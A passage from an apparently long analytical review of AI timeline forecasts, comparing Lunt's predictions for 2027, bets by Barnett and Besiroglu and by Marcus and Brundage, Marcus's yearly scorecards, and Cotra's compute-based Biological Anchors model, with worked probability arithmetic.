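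Part of his argument still holds after the correction. Information travels only upwards through the layers, so what the model concludes in its top layer can reach the lower ones only through the text it writes. Kokotajlo agreed that this was probably a significant handicap, but he thought written reasoning could still be enough for a superhuman coder. He argued that a person whose short-term memory vanished every ten seconds would be helpless at first, but would learn to think in writing after years of practice. This would waste effort, but the first aeroplanes were also much worse than later ones.

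Another commenter pointed out that critics had spent seven years giving architectural reasons why language models would soon stop improving, and the models had kept improving. A new argument of this type should explain how it differs from the ones that failed. Lunt replied that the benchmarks measured only shallow thinking, so gains on them were not evidence about deep thinking. This reply protects his theory from most of the evidence, and he admitted that his only way of measuring deep thinking was his own judgement.

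Kokotajlo suggested a better test, which was to invent three simple board games, have language models and people who had never seen them play against each other, and repeat this every year. If GPT-5 was hardly better than its predecessors, he would expect AI to take longer. Lunt ran a similar pilot with friends and family, described in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, with six tournaments among six players, or 90 games. In a comment on *Shallow vs Deep Thinking*, he said the models differed in strength but were closer together on complex games than on simple ones. His theory predicts this, but the scores of weak players also bunch together on any test that is too hard for all of them, so the pilot is only slight evidence for it.

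### "Timelines are longer than 2027"

Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list. *AI 2027* had been about his 80th percentile for speed, so in his median case the world at the end of 2027 looked much more like Lunt's description than like the scenario. He gave only a few items less than even odds. For example, he thought models might already be able to tell funny new jokes, and he doubted, without much confidence, that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau.

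Kokotajlo said more bluntly that the list seemed to him to amount to "Timelines are longer than 2027", and that all of the scenario's authors believed that too. He asked Lunt when he thought the chance of a superhuman coder would reach 50%.

Lunt was reluctant to give a forecast because he thought progress came in jumps that nobody could predict. In 1902, for example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb called powered flight impractical if not impossible, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. Lunt still had a fairly strong sense of what 2027 would be like, and he put the superhuman coder and all the later milestones at least ten years after it. He gave 2050 as his 50% date but called this prediction so uncertain "as to be essentially worthless".

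Kokotajlo thanked Lunt for his list. Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2029. He thought a superhuman coder would probably arrive within about five years, and the rest of his team thought within about ten, while Lunt seemed confident that it would not arrive before 2037. Both men expected 2027 to end without a superhuman coder, but they disagreed about whether one would arrive between 2028 and 2036. Lunt's list did not cover that disagreement because every prediction on it stopped at the end of 2027.

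### How much a slower outcome would prove

Suppose a scenario's author gives an 80% chance that events will go more slowly than the scenario, and a sceptic gives 99%. (Lunt gave no probability for 2027, so the 99% is a guess at what confidence like his amounts to.) If events do go more slowly, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.80} \approx 1.24$$

in the sceptic's favour. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now favour the sceptic by 55 to 45. If events go as fast as the scenario or faster, the ratio is $0.20/0.01$, or 20 to 1 in the author's favour, and the even odds become 95 to 5. It would take 14 separate slow outcomes of this kind to cancel a single fast one.

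A bet about mathematics shows the same effect with real forecasts. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's was about 8% and Yudkowsky's about 16%. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or 1.1 to 1. Models did win gold in 2025, as *Hurtling through 2026* mentions, and that result favored Yudkowsky by 2 to 1.

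So "slower than *AI 2027*" is a poor test because both sides think it very likely. It also has no lower limit, so it would come true whether AI progressed at 90% of the scenario's pace or investors lost faith and progress stopped. One commenter on Lunt's list avoided this by assigning probabilities to several outcomes. He gave 75% to a world that still felt fairly normal at the end of 2027, with somewhat more progress than Lunt expected. He gave about 8% each to progress as fast as in *AI 2027*, to some other strange future, and to a bust in which most people agreed that the investment in AI had been a mistake. A forecast like his can be wrong by predicting too little progress or too much. Lunt's predictions about video games and companions also partly set a lower limit, since they would fail if AI stood still.

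A detailed scenario is also a poor target because it will very likely be wrong somewhere, even if its author judged the pace correctly. If it contains twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 12%. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, both happened in late 2022. A critic who said in 2021 that it would be wrong would have been correct, even though these two events came earlier than the scenario predicted.

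One commenter accused Lunt of exploiting this by denying a set of specific predictions that were unlikely to all come true. That is not quite fair, because Lunt predicted that none of the dramatic events would happen, which is a stronger claim than saying that some of them wouldn't. If there are five such events, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance that none occurs is 59%, so this item could easily fail.

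Lunt worried that when the public noticed in 2028 that the scenario had not come true, people might dismiss AI safety as they had dismissed the apocalypse predicted for 2012. A ratio of 1.24 to 1 is much too small to justify that reaction, or to justify concluding from a quiet 2027 that language models can't think deeply.

The same outcome would be stronger evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026. If one of its forecasters puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 50% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a year without one would favour the sceptic by about 2 to 1.

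### Telling two forecasts apart year by year

Once both sides give a full probability distribution, each further year without the predicted event gives some evidence about which forecast is better. The figures in this table are invented for illustration. The fast forecaster's median for the superhuman coder is 2029, as Kokotajlo's was in the exchange, and the slow forecaster's is about 2050.

| End of | Fast forecaster: chance it has not arrived | Slow forecaster: chance it has not arrived | If it has not arrived, odds for the slow view | If it arrived since the previous row, odds for the fast view |
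|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80% | 99% | 1.2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 2028 | 65% | 98% | 1.5 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 2029 | 50% | 97% | 1.9 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 2030 | 40% | 96% | 2.4 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2032 | 28% | 94% | 3.4 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 2035 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Someone who started with even odds and saw no superhuman coder by the end of 2030 should favour the slow forecaster by 71 to 29. That shift is noticeable but far from decisive, and it already includes the evidence from all the earlier years of waiting. An arrival in 2028 would be much stronger evidence, giving odds of 94 to 6 for the fast forecaster. An arrival in 2034 would barely favour either forecaster, because both thought that date unlikely.

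Waiting without seeing the milestone is stronger evidence against a fast forecast when that forecast is narrow. The fast forecaster in the table gives a 20% chance to the years after 2035, so waiting until then can count at most 5 to 1 against that view. Kokotajlo's forecast of August 2026 for the Automated Coder was much narrower, with a 90th percentile of April 2030. If the milestone has not arrived by then, that will count almost 10 to 1 in favour of a sceptic who had thought this 96% likely.

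### Whether low-confidence numbers are worthless

Lunt disliked such figures because a probability may reflect ignorance rather than knowledge. He wrote that we give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because we know about coins, but someone who gives a 50% chance that God exists may simply have no idea. He found the second type of number throughout the research behind *AI 2027*. To estimate the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, that research gave four possibilities probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. It used guesses of zero, two, five and five years respectively for how long the step would take human researchers. The percentages were all fairly close to 25%, which is what someone who knew nothing would give each of four options. Lunt asked why they weren't 0.001% or 99.999%.

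He also objected that the calculations gave a false impression of precision. He compared them to a man saying he is highly uncertain when he will die, but estimates that it will be on a particular Thursday in 2073, at three seconds past 4:18 in the afternoon. Lifland conceded that the forecasts relied on a lot of guesswork and that their summaries should have carried a stronger warning. But he still thought they were among the best available, and said that people have to base their expectations on something.

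Lunt is right that arithmetic can't make a guess more reliable, and nobody should plan around his figure of 2050 as if he had measured it. But Kokotajlo only wanted to know where the two of them disagreed, and a rough number was good enough for that.

Forecasters can also express low confidence by spreading their probability widely. Someone who has no idea when superhuman coders will arrive should give a fair chance to 2029 and 2030, but Lunt did not. He was very unsure about 2050 but seemed quite sure that they would not arrive before 2037, and this second belief set him apart from Kokotajlo. His 10th percentile would have been more useful than his median.

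Putting numbers on a view also shows whether its parts are consistent. Suppose we take Newcomb's mistake as the model and treat the decisive breakthrough as equally likely in every year. For a forecaster at the end of 2025, a median at the end of 2050 then implies a 2.7% chance each year, or 26% by the end of 2036. That is far too high for someone who expects no superhuman coder before 2037. Lunt could answer that several breakthroughs have to come one after another, or that the hardware has to come first. His estimate of a millionfold increase in computing power is an argument of the second type. If he relies on it, his confidence about the next ten years rests on what he called a very rough guess, and not on the unpredictability of breakthroughs.

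One event can't refute a probability, but a long list of probabilities can be checked against outcomes. About four in five of the items a forecaster puts at 80% should come true. Lunt made a list but did not give probabilities. When a commenter complained that some items were ambiguous, he said he was fine with that because the loose wording reflected his uncertainty. A precise statement with a 60% chance would have expressed the same doubt, and he could not have reinterpreted it later.

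### The list in December 2026

With a year to go, predictions that something will not happen can already have failed, but they can't yet have come true.

The prediction about scientific breakthroughs failed most clearly, because Claude and a mathematician together proved the Riemann hypothesis. Lunt might not count this proof, since he wrote in January 2026 that he would give AI no credit for a breakthrough unless it did the work by itself. But his original prediction made an exception only for accidents, and this proof was not an accident. The proof also counts against his theory, because no model could have memorised a solution that did not yet exist, and mathematicians had been trying every insight they had on the problem since it was posed in 1859.

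The claim that AI will not substantially speed up software projects has proved wrong for at least some projects. In early 2026, Cotra described agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a huge game to a new platform, all from very precise specifications. Each project would have taken people weeks or months. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that were expected to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. AI did worse on less tidy work. METR reported in March 2026 that many code changes that pass the SWE-bench benchmark's tests would not be accepted into the actual projects. The part of the claim about games remains open until July 2027. Several visual novels on sale are advertised as made almost entirely by AI, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, but AI could not yet make an outstanding one from a one-paragraph description.

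Lunt's prediction that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" also looks unlikely to hold. Most people would consider even a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, a meaningful contribution.

A broadly acknowledged plateau looked more plausible a year ago. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. Since then, progress has continued on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, and some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, one of them attacked forecasts based on METR's trend, then in 2026 added a note at the top: "It looks like I was wrong!" Lunt's prediction could still come true in 2027, but opinion has been moving away from it.

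Other predictions on the list have been right so far. AI has not fully automated AI research, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the longer research tasks, and Mowshowitz thinks AI still writes badly. Lunt's prediction that AI would stay on task much longer has already come true, as the growth of METR's time horizon shows.

The prediction about jokes is harder to judge. Lunt tests it with *LaughBench*, in which he asks models for new jokes and records whether he laughs. By mid-2026 none had made him laugh. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable had occasionally made him smile, which he took as "a spark of intelligence" that earlier models had shown less of. Lunt is both the forecaster and the only judge, and a commenter had already laughed out loud at a line a model included in ordinary writing. Still, Lunt can repeat the test, and he reported a result that went slightly against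 his forecast.

Lunt's prediction about basic mistakes can hardly fail, because a few blunders are enough to confirm it, however rare they become. In January 2026, he described how Claude Opus 4.5 had insisted there was no way to change an icon's line thickness and had proposed altering the old icon to match the new one. There is more systematic evidence, such as a review of reasoning failures by Caltech and Stanford researchers, which Marcus discussed in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*. But a prediction about how often models fail at a fixed set of simple tasks would have been more informative.

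Several items are too vague to judge. Lunt predicted that nothing "particularly scary" would happen beyond the "hype-driven scariness" of 2025. Mother Jones has since reported that the AI safety community is increasingly alarmed, but the two sides dispute whether hype is driving that alarm. He allowed for AI taking jobs in "a few specific fields" but not "a large number" of them, without saying how many that would be. He also predicted that he would still have to drive any car he bought. One commenter believed in 2025 that self-driving technology was already good enough and that regulation was the main obstacle. Lunt, who lives in Canada, asked whether it could cope with a blizzard at night, so whether his prediction holds may depend on the weather where he lives.

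## Two bets and a yearly scorecard: Barnett and Besiroglu, and Gary Marcus

Lunt recorded his predictions but gave no probabilities and bet no money on them. In April 2022 two other sceptics, the forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, offered to bet against people who thought dangerously capable AI might be only a few years away. Gary Marcus, also a sceptic, publishes predictions every year, grades them himself, and has a bet that runs until the end of 2027.

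### Seven events by January 2026

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post whose author put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) They named seven events and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version ending on 1 January 2030, in which the other side had to stake three dollars for every dollar Barnett and Besiroglu put up.

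| Event | Threshold | State on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, the general-knowledge test | More than 80% on every one of its 57 subjects | Unclear: averages were near 90%, but an average can hide a weak subject |
| Training run | More than 10³⁰ operations, or a cost of $1 billion at cloud prices, for a single model | Unclear |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | More than 90% without a calculator | Happened in 2024 |
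| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt | Unclear |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal | Happened in 2025 |
| Dishwashing robot | Handles the dishes from start to finish with an error rate below 1%, less than 20% slower than a person | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No |

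Two events are enough to lose the bet. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the second, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad. The MATH result is a little less certain, because the bet excluded models that had seen the test problems in training, and commenters disagreed about whether some models had.

The two men wrote detailed rules for settling disputes. For instance, they would use a particular blog post's figure for the normal time to unload a dishwasher, and if a robot's performance was in doubt, they would email the paper's first author. Two people accepted, one betting $500 against $500 on the 2026 version and the other $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

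The 2026 bet was at even money, so Barnett and Besiroglu could expect to gain only if they thought it more than 50% likely that at most one event would happen by then. For the 2030 bet, they needed only 25% confidence that they would win, while the person on the other side needed 75%. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet. One commenter pointed out that readers could agree with the alarmed post, which gave a probability of little more than 30% for something more extreme, and still refuse the bet.

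A list of seven events also gives a sceptic many ways to lose. If each event has the same probability $p$ and they are independent, the chance of at most one is

$$(1-p)^7 + 7p(1-p)^6$$

which drops to one half when $p$ is about 23%. The events were not really independent, since several relied on the same language models, so 23% is only a rough guide. But it shows that Barnett and Besiroglu needed most of their seven events to be quite unlikely, and several were not.

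### A concession almost three years early

In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored more than 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and read through them. Many were routine, and the 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He said he had mainly learned that the test was easy, and he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. A commenter who expected to win anyway offered a second bet that replaced MATH with something else, and Barnett declined.

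By November, Barnett thought he would probably lose. When he conceded on 16 March 2023, he did not think he had lost yet, but he thought a win would probably come from a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both paid.

In a long comment he reviewed the list and found mistakes in almost every item. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend was heading above 90%. The computing power used for training had been doubling every six months. At that rate it would grow 128-fold in three and a half years, easily meeting the spending threshold. The APPS tests sometimes passed incorrect programs. The limit of one major mistake per 100,000 miles was less strict than he had imagined, since most people drive much further than that in a lifetime. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

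On the page for Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons for the likely loss. His timelines had been too long, and he had not noticed that he would lose if past trends continued. He could have avoided the second mistake. A forecaster who bets on slow progress should first extend the existing trend to the deadline, then explain why progress will fall short of it.

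The bet also did not test what Barnett cared about most. He had chosen benchmarks because people who expect a sudden AI takeoff and people who expect a gradual one both think AI will do well on benchmarks first. But he saw a huge gap between good scores and large effects on the economy. Over about two years, his median forecast for an AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. Even after this big change, his timeline for transformative AI was long, and losing the bet did not contradict it.

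In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts and grades, Taylor quotes a later forecast by Barnett that fits his view better. Barnett did not expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029, but he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029. Besiroglu has since bet on fast progress, wagering with the mathematician Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each.

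### Marcus's case against scaling

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a month before Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had described scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the model's error by about the same fraction. Many people in the field concluded that larger models would lead to AGI.

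The error here is in predicting the next word of a text. Marcus argued that a model can keep improving at this without understanding what it reads, and that the usual benchmarks would not reveal the difference. He also pointed out that a scaling law is an observed regularity, like the long run of improvements in computer chips, and might stop holding at any time. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) quotes these two passages as the centre of the earlier essay.

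Marcus's forecasts rest on an argument he has made since 1998, that a neural network learns patterns from examples and does badly when a new case differs too much from them. More data covers more cases, but new ones keep arising. So he expected unreliable answers, invented facts and foolish errors of reasoning to persist however large the models became. He favored neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols that apply in the same way to familiar and unfamiliar cases.

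Part of this has held up well. After GPT-4, AI companies did add a new technique, training models to reason at length before they answer. Marcus warned in early 2025 that companies were showing off such models on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and that the method would probably work less well in the open-ended real world. METR's tests of November 2026 fit that warning, since models did very well on tasks that a program can score but failed to design a single useful evaluation.

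The claim about neurosymbolic AI is weaker. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, also from early 2025, Marcus counted the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its developers used rules to check some of its answers during training. But the rules only grade the answers, and the trained model is still a neural network. If that counts as neurosymbolic, almost any successful training method could confirm his forecast.

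His claim that "scaling alone will not produce AGI" is also limited to one method. Proponents' dates depend on whether AI improves quickly by any method, and companies have kept finding new ones. Someone who took the essay's title to mean that progress was about to stop would have been badly wrong.

### What he has conceded, and his position in 2026

Marcus has conceded little of his technical argument. In a March 2024 report card, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through the essay line by line and marked nearly everything "still true". He said he would only have softened the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. A year later he admitted that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

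His larger concessions are about money. At the start of 2025 he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had not been sure OpenAI would get another big funding round. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He thought the end had come, because Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and those of the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. He had been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and had suggested valuations could start to fall in 2025. Even if the fall continues, anyone who acted on the first warning was more than three years early.

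In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are not evidence of general intelligence, which requires reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. In *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, published in May, Marcus was still recommending neurosymbolic methods, along with world models, which explicitly represent how things in the world behave.

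Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, later called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. A gifted mathematician had guided the work for months. Claude had also relied on two tools that have no close equivalent in medicine or business: Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over years.

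Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess. His point about checking is good and agrees with what he had said about verifiable methods in 2024. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for a wide range of work.

### Sixteen out of seventeen

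Marcus' yearly predictions should show whether his theory gives him any knowledge that others lack. He made seven for 2024 and judged them all "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced that December. Marcus asked one of his critics to score the same list. The critic gave him 3.25 points out of seven and said that four was arguable but five would be a serious stretch.

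They disagreed most about the prediction "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". GPT-5 did not appear in 2024. Marcus had taken a real risk, since a forecast that January gave it a 76% chance of arriving by the end of the year. The critic still marked the prediction false, because he considered the new reasoning models a massive advance. Marcus complained that he had named an explicit yardstick and got no credit for meeting it. Both have a point, because the prediction combined a claim about GPT-5, which came true, with a broader claim about massive advances, which is open to dispute.

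In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his predictions into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, without marking them one by one. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gives a crowd's probabilities for several of the predictions, though these date from late 2025, when the forecasters had already seen most of the year. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a list of markets, covers another prediction.

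| Prediction for 2025 | His confidence | What others expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% of the workforce replaced by AI | High | Metaculus: 99.9% likely | Right |
| No AGI | High | Metaculus: 4% chance of AGI. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any one human | Right |
| Profits from AI models modest or absent | High | OpenAI itself expected no profit before 2029 | Right |
| No system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | High | Manifold: 28% chance that one would | Right |
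| AI agents far from reliable | High | OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected agents to join the workforce | Mostly right |
| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | Medium | Investors were still paying more | Wrong for OpenAI, which reached $500 billion in October |
| Possibly no "GPT-5 level" leap, as judged by consensus | Low | Metaculus: 75% chance of one | Disputed |

Nearly everyone would have agreed with the first three predictions and with several others on the high-confidence list, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and that power consumption would rise. Proponents would have rejected the prediction about agents, and about a quarter of the market rejected the one about the ten tasks, so Marcus deserves credit for both. The predictions on which he disagreed most with others were mostly in the medium- and low-confidence groups, which the score of 16 out of 17 leaves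 out.

Marcus was honest about his confidence, and 16 out of 17 is about what someone who is 95% sure of each prediction should expect. But a forecaster can get such a score by choosing easy questions. A better measure would compare him with the crowd on each prediction, so that he got no credit for agreeing with it that AI would not replace a tenth of the workforce in one year.

Outside graders who assessed the same forecasts mostly support Marcus. Taylor marked his prediction about the ten tasks correct. She thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the ten. She also marked Musk's forecast mostly false, along with one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known forecasts, all predicting fast progress, and only the one about the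 Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Taylor warned that people who make bold forecasts about the near future tend to be optimists, so such lists will contain many failed forecasts of fast progress. She had also underestimated progress herself in 2023, when she doubted that models would cope with a certain kind of word puzzle by 2025, which they did.

So Marcus did better than Musk and Altman in 2025. His record is much less useful for judging whether he is a better guide than the *AI 2027* team, who did not expect AGI that year either.

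### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has tried several times to get proponents to bet. In 2022 he offered Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Others joined in, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the offer to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday* lists the five tasks, of which AI would have to do three: understand a new novel, understand a new film, cook in a kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes another bet, which Marcus offered when Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and which an investor raised to $10 million. Musk accepted neither bet.

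Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without making anything up.
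4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
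9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide, and can count a task as achieved even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate systems would not count. After Litt raised concerns about the last task, the two softened it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert correctly.

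If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes Brundage should be at least 91% confident, because $20,000 is ten elevenths of the total. Marcus needs only to think he has at least a 9% chance of winning, so his acceptance is very weak evidence of what he believes, and the two asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025 and 14.5% by late that year. Both men also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

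Completing eight of the ten tasks is harder than it sounds. An AI that does the first six and the last one has completed only seven, so it must also write at a Pulitzer or Oscar level or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. One reader told Marcus that any of those three achievements would go well beyond AGI, and that the terms of the bet probably favoured him.

With just over a year left, mathematics and code look the most promising for Brundage. AI has produced an enormous proof in Lean, and agents have written large programs, though from very precise specifications rather than a chat with a non-expert. Writing looks the least promising. If the books and screenplays fail, Brundage needs every other task, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. The Riemann proof may not qualify as that discovery, because the task allows little or no human involvement and Marcus stresses how much Alpöge guided the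 proof. The outcome of the bet may depend on how much human help the judges accept.

### Why few people bet

Barnett was surprised that so few people took his offer, given how weak his thresholds were. One commenter suspected that people who talked about short timelines did not fully believe in them. Barnett thought that most people, like him, had not looked closely at the benchmarks. The terms may also explain some of the reluctance. Someone who staked $1,500 until 2030 to win $500 would earn less than 4% a year even if certain to win, and commenters pointed out that an index fund should do better.

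Someone can also refuse a bet because they agree with the prediction. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Scott Alexander that he would find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander turned him down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same thing. They disagreed about whether the next model would fix particular faults of the current one, which the bet would not have tested.

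People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to bet money on it, because they don't expect to be alive to spend their winnings. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their seven events fell well short of AGI, so a winner could still expect to spend the money. This answer works for bets on early milestones, but not for bets on the catastrophe itself.

In bets on the end of the world, the economist Bryan Caplan has the optimist pay first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 and found nobody else willing until Greg Colburn accepted in 2026. Caplan paid Colburn $250. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation. Ignoring interest, Colburn should take this bet only if he thinks the world is at least 50% likely to end by then.

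If the world survives, however, he will have borrowed at about 20% a year above inflation. Even someone sure of doom would do better with an ordinary bank loan, which is cheaper and can be much larger, so the lack of takers is poor evidence about what people believe. The man who took Barnett's bet on 2030 said he wasn't worried about such details, because he mainly wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously.

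## Forecasts of slower progress based on computing power

Marcus expects AI to fall short because of how neural networks learn. Others who expect slower progress accept that more computing power, or compute, produces better AI, but argue that nobody can keep adding it at the present rate.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute, algorithms and data are the three inputs that drive frontier AI. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would be roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030. Few technologies have grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compares fourfold yearly growth in training compute with mobile phones, which doubled each year at their peak, and genome sequencing, which grew 3.3-fold.

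Better chips account for only part of this growth, and the rest has to come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, an equivalent run on that trend would cost about $525 billion in five years and $276 trillion in ten, more than twice the world's annual economic output. So growth in compute has to slow at some point. Forecasters disagree about when, and about how much AI progress will slow with it.

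### Effective compute

Researchers also find ways to get the same performance out of less compute. Effective compute puts both kinds of improvement on one scale:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Physical compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. If a company trains a model with four times as many FLOP as last year, and its algorithms now need only a third as many to get the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

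### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this idea in a draft report to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the method.

Cotra first estimated how much compute would be available. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. She projected how much companies would spend on their largest training runs in later years and how cheap chips would become.

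Then she needed the amount of compute that would be enough. Nobody knew, so she took six guesses from biology and gave each a weight:

| Anchor: training takes as much compute as... | Weight |
|---|---|
| a human brain uses while growing up | 5% |
| a brain-sized network needs if it gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| the same network needs if feedback takes somewhat longer | 30% |
| the same network needs if feedback takes very long | 15% |
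| a network needs if it has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has information | 10% |
| all nervous systems used in the course of evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were too low. The anchors differ enormously. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 10²⁴ in thirty years, only ten times what it took to train GPT-3. The evolution anchor is around 10⁴¹ operations.

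These requirements assumed 2020 algorithms, so Cotra lowered them a little for each later year to allow for better algorithms. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution of requirements below the compute available by that year. She arrived at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early critic called the report the most useful one on the subject but doubted that it should make anyone much less uncertain. The critic noted that the report's combined distribution for the compute needed spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

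### The parameter that was wrong

By early 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, although most of Cotra's report had held up well. She was right that compute would drive progress, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while later estimates are nearer 200%.

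Cotra's figure came mainly from one study, which trained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The last of the six needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The requirement therefore halved about every 16 months, a 68% yearly gain in efficiency. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Of the main parts of her model, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

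Even the study's own figure would have been much too low. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains for a task like AlexNet's, and efficiency improves much faster on frontier tasks.

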